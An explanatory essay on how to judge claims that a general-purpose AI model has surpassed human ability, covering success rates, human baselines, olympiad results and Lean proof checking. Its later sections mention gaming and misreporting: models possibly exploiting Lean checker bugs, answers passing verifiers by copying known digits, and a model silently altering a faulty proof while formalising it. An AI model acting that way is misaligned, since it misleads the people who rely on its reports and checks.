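# Judging claims that a single general-purpose AI model has exceeded human capability

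## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A general-purpose AI model is one trained model that its developer offers for many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software, answering medical questions and attempting mathematics. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and reason at length. Since 2025 the companies that build these models, and some of the people who use them, have reported results that no person had achieved. Most of these are proofs of mathematical statements that had gone unproved for years or decades. Such reports easily lead to the claim that the model has exceeded human capability. Whether they support that claim depends on facts that the companies often leave out.

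### Specialised systems and general-purpose models

Computers have long outperformed people in fields that their builders chose in advance. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, in 2016. Both were specialised systems, whose engineers fitted the search and the scoring of positions to a single game. Deep Blue could not have played draughts, so its win was evidence about chess and very little else.

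Mathematics has had specialised systems too, such as DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) contrasts it with the general-purpose language model that OpenAI used on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. The difference between specialised and general-purpose systems is a matter of degree. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", so it may have had some. When OpenAI (2026) announced a result on the unit distance problem in geometry, it said that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, scaffolded it to search through proof strategies or targeted it at that problem. These three claims need separate assessment because one could be true without the others.

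Some systems are hybrids of a general-purpose model and other software. AlphaEvolve, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, uses Google's general-purpose model Gemini to write computer programs and a genetic algorithm to improve them by keeping and varying the better candidates. The software around Gemini suits problems in which each candidate solution can be scored, and AlphaEvolve's successes are partly due to that software.

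It matters which kind of system succeeds. If a model solves a problem that nobody prepared it for, the abilities it used came from training that also serves its other uses, so similar successes may follow in fields not yet tested. OpenAI drew this inference in May 2026, when it named biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine as fields where the same abilities would be useful.

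Inferring broad ability from success on hard problems is reasonable but easy to overdo. In people, related abilities tend to go together, so someone who can prove a research theorem can almost certainly do first-year algebra. But Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that the models he had worked with combined subtle, original and correct ideas with many basic errors that no trained person would make. A model's success on the hardest problems in a subject therefore doesn't establish its ability in the rest of that subject, let alone in another one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a similar concern about tests. Researchers often report a score on a mathematics test as if it were mathematical ability, yet paraphrasing the questions or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score drastically.

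### The sequence of claims

The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's survey of the field, recorded that language systems reached human level around 2020 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests that researchers had built after earlier systems outgrew its predecessor. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. On 8 September it released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about a question on the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that on 6 October the company announced solutions to at least 372 further problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, claimed a proof of the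 Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He said he had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

### One puzzle, 100 attempts

This section uses an invented example to introduce its terms. A company gives its model a tiling puzzle that nobody is known to have solved. It runs the model 100 times and spends up to $2 on each run. The runs differ because a language model picks its words partly by chance. One run produces a correct tiling, and the other 99 produce a wrong one or none at all. The company posts the correct tiling under the headline "Our model solves puzzle that defeated everyone", without mentioning the 99 failed runs.

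The *model* is the trained network, which is identical in all 100 runs. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around it that supplies the puzzle, lets the model run code, and may check each tiling and prompt the model to try again when two tiles overlap. A model runs *unscaffolded* when one instance of it works from one prompt, with no outside tools, checking loop or other copies. An *agent* is a copy of the model that works through a task step by step, often with tools. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents. For the October results, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A single agent may still have tools and a checking loop, so a single-agent result is not necessarily unscaffolded.

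An *attempt* is one complete run on one problem, ending in success or failure, under a stated limit called the *budget*. A developer may set the budget in money, time or tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. In the example, the budget is $2 per attempt and $200 for the whole exercise, so the company paid $200 for its tiling, not $2.

Readers can misread the costs reported in announcements. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, took this as the cost of each problem. He also remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Budgets also vary greatly. Axios' *OpenAI's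 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars".

The *success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, here 1 in 100. If the company had instead given the model 100 different puzzles, once each, and it had solved one, the rate would still be 1 percent and the post would look the same. But the original result means the model rarely solves this puzzle, while a model tested on 100 different puzzles might solve one of them every time and the other 99 never.

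Judging a claim also requires knowing what counted as a success. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, it improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8. Its success rate was 34 percent if success means beating the best known solution, and 88 percent if matching it is enough.

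Developers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 percent, pass@1 is 1 percent, pass@10 is about 10 percent and pass@100 is about 63 percent. A company can therefore get a solution more often than not from a model that nearly always fails, provided that it runs the model often enough and someone can identify the correct answer. For a tiling, a short program can do this almost instantly. If an expert needed an hour to check each answer, finding one correct answer would take about 100 hours on average, and a 1 percent success rate would be of little use.

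*Repeatability* is how often a success recurs when someone runs the same model again on the same task under the same conditions. *Replication* is a success obtained by a different team, or with a different model or scaffold. If a company doesn't give outsiders access to its model, they can't test its repeatability or check whether another team gets the same result with it, but they can still try the task with another model.

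Suppose a hobbyist posted the tiling on a forum years ago. It may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found it by searching the web during the run. *Contamination* is the presence of the solution, or much of it, in material the model trained on or could look up. It makes some other evidence harder to interpret. A model that reproduces the tiling on every attempt might be very good at tilings or might have memorised this one, and the success rate alone is not enough to determine which.

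Test designers can reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a test's problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. For First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It proposes dropping those solved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, and comparing models on the rest.

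Two terms concern the human side of the comparison. An *open problem* is a question with no known published solution at the time of the attempt. A problem can be open however little people have tried to solve it. If a puzzle "defeated everyone", a thousand enthusiasts might have tried it over thirty years, or two people might have tried it for an afternoon. A *human baseline*, which the company in the example lacks, is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same task under stated conditions.

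### Five questions

An announcement like the company's invites readers to answer several questions at once. They are easier to judge one at a time:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Is it new?
3. Is it beyond people?
4. Did the model do it alone?
5. Would it happen again?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Correctness comes first, because without it there is no result to discuss. Publication doesn't guarantee correctness. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematics has an unusually strong check in *Lean*, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that while Lean can confirm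 that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, people still have to confirm that this claim accurately states the famous problem.

A correct result may not be new. According to Quanta Magazine, much of AI's extra power in mathematics in the years before 2025 seemed to come from finding forgotten proofs in obscure references. This helps a mathematician who needs the proof, but it is not a discovery.

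A result can also be new without being beyond what people can do. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four who tested AlphaEvolve, thought that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of their results in a few months. He was struck that he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of those areas, got comparable results in a day or two. Calling a result "beyond people" can mean that nobody could have achieved it, that nobody had achieved it, or that nobody could have achieved it so quickly, and each meaning requires different evidence. On language tests, the standard has often been lower still. Kearns notes that "superhuman" can mean only that a model scored above the average human accuracy on the same questions.

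The Riemann claim separates the fourth question from the first three. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof the day after Alpöge published it. If they are right, the result is correct and new, and it answers a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years. But the model did not produce it alone. Alpöge says that he found a way around the main obstacle to extending a 1969 proof, and he credits Claude with the crucial steps after that. It is unknown how much either could have done without the other.

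The last term is recurrence, or how common such successes are. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the best AI results in mathematics show that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but that it is still hard to tell how common such results are among problems of significant interest. Tao more bluntly described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Which questions matter depends on the decision. A number theorist who wants to use a result can stop after the first question, and an editor deciding whether to publish it can stop after the second. Neither needs the fifth, because a proof is valid whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth, and others can build on the theorem at once. The fifth matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next problem, because one valid proof doesn't show that the model is good at proving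 theorems, just as one correct tiling doesn't show that the company's model is good at tilings.

The claim that a single general-purpose model has exceeded human capability requires a yes to all five questions. For a contest or a test, where the answers already exist, "new" means that the model did not have access to the answer. A yes to the third question has no clear meaning until someone specifies which people, working under which conditions, the model is said to have surpassed.

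## Choosing the human comparison

People differ so much in ability that there is no single human level for a model to exceed. Announcements use words like "superhuman" for at least five different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better than the average person | Scores of an ordinary, described sample of people on the same tasks |
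| Better than experts | Scores of people with a stated qualification in the subject, who had reason to try hard |
| Better than the best individual | The score of the strongest known person, or a contest that the strongest people enter |
| Better than a team with tools and time | The result of a group that could confer, look things up and take as long as such work normally takes |
| Cheaper or faster at equal quality | Full cost and time on both sides, at the same level of quality |

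Random sampling is a poor way to find the best individual. On average, the top scorer among n randomly chosen people outranks a fraction n/(n + 1) of the population. The best of ten people is therefore better than about 91 percent of everyone, and the best of 400 is better than about 99.8 percent, which is still far from the best in the world. The Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches avoided this problem because decades of open competition had already identified the strongest players.

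Claims about cost are separate from the other claims, because a model can outperform people and still cost more. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which human test-takers averaged 64.2 percent. According to ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit foundation that runs the test, the model cost about $200 a puzzle, more than ten times the $17 for a person.

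### One test, several verdicts

The successor test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation tried out candidate tasks on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they got right. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts.

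At the launch, ARC Prize published two scores for its human participants. The "human panel (at least 2 humans)" scored 100 percent, and the panel's average was 60 percent. No individual participant scored 100 percent. The foundation had discarded every task that fewer than two people solved, so the panel was bound to score 100 percent on the rest, however hard the puzzles were.

A panel has the same advantage as a model that gets many attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report*. If each of nine people independently has a chance q of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

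1 − (1 − q)^9 − 9q(1 − q)^8.

If q is one half, a task has a 98 percent chance of passing the filter. If only one person in nine could solve it, the chance is still about 26 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that some of the tasks in the test probably got in this way.

The human average also depends on which tasks are counted and how the results are averaged. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62 percent of the grids they attempted, including those in tasks that the foundation later rejected. For the tasks it kept, the figure is 66 percent of attempts, or 75 percent when the results are averaged task by task. The LessWrong post argues that easy practice tasks raise the 75 percent figure. Its author read off a chart that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people solved a typical task in the set used for scoring models, which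 gives an average of 53 percent or lower. ARC Prize's figure of 60 percent is supposed to be the average for that same set.

The post gives scores for two models. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had 52.9 percent, and Google's Gemini Deep Think had 85 percent.

| Human comparison | Human score | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Gemini Deep Think (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, according to ARC Prize | 60% | Below | Above |
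| Average, according to the LessWrong post | 53% or lower | About level or above | Above |
| Best individual | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown |
| Panel, at least two solvers per task | 100% | Below | Below |

The comparison lacks a best individual because each participant tried only about 33 grids, and the post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100 percent on the 120 tasks that the models face. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 a task, compared with the $17 that ARC Prize spent on people and the $2 to $5 for which it thinks people could do the work. Whether the model was cheaper at equal quality depends on which human average one accepts.

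ARC Prize has a good reason to report the panel's result, because it wants puzzles that are feasible for people and hard for AI systems, and two independent solvers are decent evidence that a puzzle is feasible. But on a leaderboard, the panel's 100 percent appears next to the score of a single model with two guesses per task, while the nine or ten people on the panel had up to 20 guesses in total. A fair comparison would be between a panel of people and a panel of models.

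### How a human baseline is built

A human baseline comes from an experiment on people, and the experimenters' choices can change it by more than the gap between the model's score and the human score. Language tests from the early 2020s are a well-documented example. On one of them, SuperGLUE, the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard a few years after systems had matched it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores on this and similar tests were obtained.

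The first choice is whom to test, and it can change the human score considerably. On ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles, while 1,729 workers recruited online averaged 64 percent on a public set that researchers generally consider easier. For six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, its creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, trained them on 30 examples, and kept those who scored at or above the median. The resulting group was neither a random sample of the public nor a group of language experts.

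The number of questions also matters, as does whether people and models answer the same ones. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no reading questions, the five leading systems answered the whole test set, while people answered 100 questions, or 3 percent of it, and scored 89.0 percent. If those 100 questions were a random sample, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about ±6 points. The best of the five systems scored 92.4 percent, so its "superhuman" lead of 3.4 points could have come entirely from the choice of questions.

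Low pay and short time limits tend to push human scores down. Workers on one SuperGLUE reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Tedeschi and colleagues suspect partly explains the systems' large lead on that task. Workers on SQuAD, another reading test, earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes. Even generous pay can encourage people to give up early. ARC-AGI-2's participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn most by abandoning hard puzzles quickly, as the LessWrong post points out. They spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each grid. Scores obtained this way are a poor estimate of what the same people could do if they had to persist.

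Tools matter most in professions whose members normally look things up. A hospital would not choose to have a physician diagnose a difficult case from memory, without colleagues, reference works or a search engine. A model that beats a physician working this way may or may not beat one who can use those resources, and only a second test could settle that.

Scoring can favour people when it combines several people's answers into one. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human answer was the majority vote of several workers. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is then right about 94 percent of the time, so a system that scores 90 percent would do better than each of the five but fall below the human baseline. On a task about word meanings, the researchers instead averaged individual scores, so the human figures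 for the two kinds of task do not measure the same thing.

Errors in the answer key can favor a model over careful human readers. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader who answers "false" is marked wrong, while a system trained on similar items may be marked right because it has learned the patterns behind such answers.

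Later human baselines are better. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, the ARC Prize foundation tested 458 members of the public. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same information, and that each person saw a game once and had one attempt at it. The test also scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human reference. The foundation originally used the second-best human player as this reference, but switched to the median player because a single lucky run could set the standard for a whole level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, but a score of 100 percent now means that a model has matched typical human play, which is a much weaker claim than matching the second-best player.

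Readers can take all this into account only if the developer reports it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts. Where a report uses a human baseline, the standard asks it to describe:

- who the people were and how the testers recruited them;
- how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's;
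- how the testers got them to perform at their best.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues on reports that put a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Wei and colleagues published their own checklist for human baselines in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with McCaslin and colleagues' standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none.

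### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad seems to avoid most of these difficulties. Every year several hundred school students, all under 20, work on the same six problems under the same rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with three problems each. Each problem is worth seven points, and a solution has to be a full written proof.

OpenAI ran an experimental general-purpose model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that it worked for the same two sessions as the contestants, without tools or the internet. Three former olympiad medallists graded its proofs for the company. They gave it 35 of 42 points, the lowest score that earned a gold medal, for five complete solutions and no answer to the sixth problem. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher,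 including five with all 42 points. Google DeepMind's model also scored 35.

How impressive an AI model's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) seems depends on which people it is compared with. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, described the result as tying for 27th place in a high-school competition. Nat McAleese, in a post about the same result, estimated that about 20 of the 17 million American students in grades 9 to 12 are at gold-medal level, or roughly one in a million. Both descriptions can be true, because the model did better than nearly all teenagers but worse than 26 of them.

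Those 26 were not necessarily the 26 best in the world, either. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that every country may send six students whatever its population, so a strong student in a large country can miss a place that a weaker one gets elsewhere. Professional mathematicians don't compete in the olympiad at all. Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with a gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

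A contest with six problems is also a very short test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from another contest in May. The contest therefore gave the models little chance to show anything new, except that they could write five long proofs without a logical gap, which Epoch AI counted as a real advance in reliability.

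The models' grading also differed from the students'. The organisers fix a marking scheme before the students' exam. Graders called coordinators then settle the marks, and each team's leader argues for its students. Google had an arrangement with the organisers, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that they certified its result. OpenAI had not entered. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, objected even to the certified grade. It called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through the full process.

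Both companies published their proofs, so anyone can check them, but the conditions under which the proofs were produced are harder to check. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of its solutions, but said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used, whether people had been involved and whether the results could be reproduced. His statement appears in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an opinion piece by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American.

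### Would a human team's medal change too?

Terence Tao, an olympiad gold medallist, explained after the contest why such conditions matter. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his argument. Tao asked readers to imagine a national team of six students competing under altered rules. The students might get several days for each problem, or be allowed to use textbooks, algebra software and the internet. Their leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form or steer them away from dead ends. They might all work on one problem together, or each write a solution and let the leader submit the best. If no solution was good enough, the team might withdraw without anyone hearing of it.

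The students would still have produced every solution themselves, but a team that could not count on bronze under exam conditions might reliably win gold under some of these altered conditions. Tao concluded that, without a controlled test that the competitors had not designed, people should be wary of simple comparisons between models, or between models and students. He declined to comment on any result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand, and said he was not singling out one company.

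There is some evidence that models are as sensitive to the format as Tao's imaginary students. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on contest problems, had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI reports MathArena's impression that this raised scores significantly. Riehl made the same complaint about contest results generally, writing that students' scores would probably improve too if several could work separately and submit only their best solution.

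Some of Tao's changes do not apply to the 2025 results, if the companies' accounts are accurate. OpenAI said that its model read the official problem statements and had no tools. Google gave its model good solutions to other problems and some general tips, but students also prepare with past solutions and tips. Other changes may well apply. Google's model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, which resembles students conferring. An equal time limit also doesn't ensure equal conditions, because a company can use more computing in the same four and a half hours, much like Tao's example of a machine in which months pass for the students while the examiners wait.

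Mowshowitz accepted the objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models with one another. A company can run copies of a model in parallel in ordinary use, so he saw no reason to forbid it in a test. He also argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all the advantages Tao described, excluding internet searches, proof software and hints that gave away part of the answer.

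He is surely right about almost any student. The problems are so hard that most people could not solve them even with extra time, and the claim that the models beat the average person holds under every change on Tao's list. The claim that they performed like gold medallists is less secure, because they scored exactly the minimum for gold and the medallists had worked alone with pen and paper. Nobody knows how many of the students just below the gold cutoff would have reached it with the models' advantages.

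### The 2026 olympiad

In July 2026, 666 students from 117 countries took part in the olympiad in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies then announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei used a system named Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind RedNote, used a language model named dots-note-3.0. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reported that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline.

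The reported scores do not all have the same standing:

| Systems | Score | Who announced it | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The companies | The olympiad's organisers, according to press reports and Xiaohongshu |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures | AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude |

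Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reported the difference in grading and noted that much of the international press had treated all six results as equivalent. Das's scores are neither the companies' own claims nor olympiad grades. An AI grader can miss a gap in a proof, and one of the models the Claude-based agents graded came from the company that makes Claude.

Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade people to give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions from the system, which answers part of Tao's objection. Those rules would still allow software to choose. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two Chinese AI models solve the maths olympiad's problems without error* (2026) points out that the two companies had not published enough to compare their computing use or number of attempts.

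The human scores also changed. The threshold for gold fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so "gold-medal level" describes a rank among one year's students on one year's problems rather than a fixed score.

Seven students also scored 42 in 2026, the maximum, so the two systems tied with them. An olympiad can show that a model has matched the best school students, but not that it has surpassed them. Showing that would require comparing the time or money each side needed to score 42, or setting a problem that the best people had tried and failed to solve.

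## Checking that the result is correct

Examiners can mark an olympiad solution against a scheme because the answer is already known, but an open problem has no such scheme, so someone has to check the model's proof itself, or any mathematical object it produced as a solution. A fluent proof may still be wrong, because language models write bad arguments as smoothly as good ones. Mathematicians can read the proof, run a program that tests the object, or have a computer check a version of the proof written in Lean.

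### Expert reading

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof counted as correct once specialists had read it and agreed it was sound. Specialists can read an argument on any subject, and reading is the only one of these checks that also teaches people why a result is true. But their approval shows only that competent readers looked for a mistake and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on who read the proof and how closely.

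Checking proofs by reading them is also slow, and readers disagree. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether AI systems can settle 68 of Erdős's open problems. It avoids relying on human graders because their judgments are subjective and they would have to repeat the work for every new system. First Proof's second round, for instance, needed thirty referees.

AI makes the shortage of readers worse, because a model can produce pages much faster than people can study them. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months just to read it.

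### Testing an object with a program

Solving some problems means finding an object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, with certain properties. If the object is hard to find but easy to check, a short program can test a model's answer, and nobody needs to follow the reasoning that led to it. The tiling puzzle was one such problem. HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, relies on programs like this, and so does Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians contributed the 50 problems in the Epoch AI set, and each has its own checking program, or verifier.

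Most open problems don't qualify, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, of which there are infinitely many, all lie on one line. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of them do, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Checking more zeros can't prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many would remain unchecked and a single one off the line would disprove it.

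Even when a problem qualifies, passing the test may not prove that the answer is correct. Some HorizonMath problems require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only approximately, and the program accepts a formula if its value matches the known digits. The match can be a coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth away from a whole number but is not one. HorizonMath therefore treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. FrontierMath: Open Problems also allows verifiers that provide only strong numerical evidence.

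A model might also pass the program's check without solving the problem, for example by copying the known digits into its answer as a constant. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, so part of its verdict depends on another model's judgment. Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its set because their verifiers were too likely to do this.

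Failures are even harder to interpret. If the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, no answer can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its open problems are unsolvable as posed. By that estimate, a system that solved every solvable problem would score between 60 and 90 percent, and nobody could tell from the score that it had solved them all.

### Formal proofs and Comparator

A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that passes establishes that the exact statement in the file follows from the axioms. A false conjecture is no obstacle, because the model can prove its negation. (In rare cases the axioms may settle the question neither way.)

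Code that compiles without errors is not yet enough, since there are ways to make Lean accept a file that proves nothing of interest. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept a solution only if it passes Comparator, a checker from the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can illustrate how it works:

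1. **Trusted statement.** People write the conjecture in Lean and check the wording. Comparator compiles their file and the model's submission in closed-off parts of the computer, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and might tamper with the verdict. It then requires the submitted theorem to be identical to the trusted one. A proof for even numbers up to a million would fail here.
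2. **Identical definitions.** A submission could keep the wording and change what it means. If "prime" meant any positive whole number, Goldbach's conjecture would be trivial. Comparator requires every definition that the statement depends on to match the trusted version.
3. **Permitted axioms.** Lean lets an author assume a claim as an axiom, or write the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
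4. **Replay through the kernel.** Some commands switch off or bypass the kernel while a file compiles. Comparator ignores the result of that compilation and runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates the submission. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that newly discovered bugs in the kernel and other Lean checkers spiked briefly that year, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people wondered whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen one try without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several checkers by different authors, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote one such checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof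 about how it works.

These safeguards were applied to the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules of the code compiled, the kernel accepted every one, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. An independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped produce the proof, but the result doesn't depend on his checks alone. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

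The lack of a Lean proof is much weaker evidence against a result than a successful Lean proof is for it. As Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, a correct argument may depend on standard results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. The model would then have to prove those results in Lean too, which can take more work than the argument itself.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

People still have to confirm that the trusted statement says what mathematicians meant. This can be hard, as it was for an Erdős problem about the density of certain sets. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may never settle on one value as you count higher, so mathematicians use several definitions. An AI system disproved the first part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another. It is still open under a third. Lean can accept both results because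 they answer different questions, and only a person who knows the subject can say which question Erdős was asking.

Checking that the formal statement matches the problem is much less work than reading the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. For OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, a committee of five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The result covers the first half of the official problem, that the theory exists, but not the second.

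Comparator also doesn't check the written proof. Companies often publish a paper in ordinary mathematical prose together with Lean code, and readers naturally assume that the code confirms the paper's proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example of why it may not. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 factorises as (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof of this that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model corrected the mistake without noting the change and returned a valid Lean proof, which a reader could have wrongly taken as confirmation of the original argument.

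A model's Lean code can depart from the mathematical prose it is meant to formalize because the model revises the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the code still follows the prose. If the prose is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue mathematically that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns all possible texts, though, and people can still compare one paper with one body of code.

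### The Navier–Stokes proof

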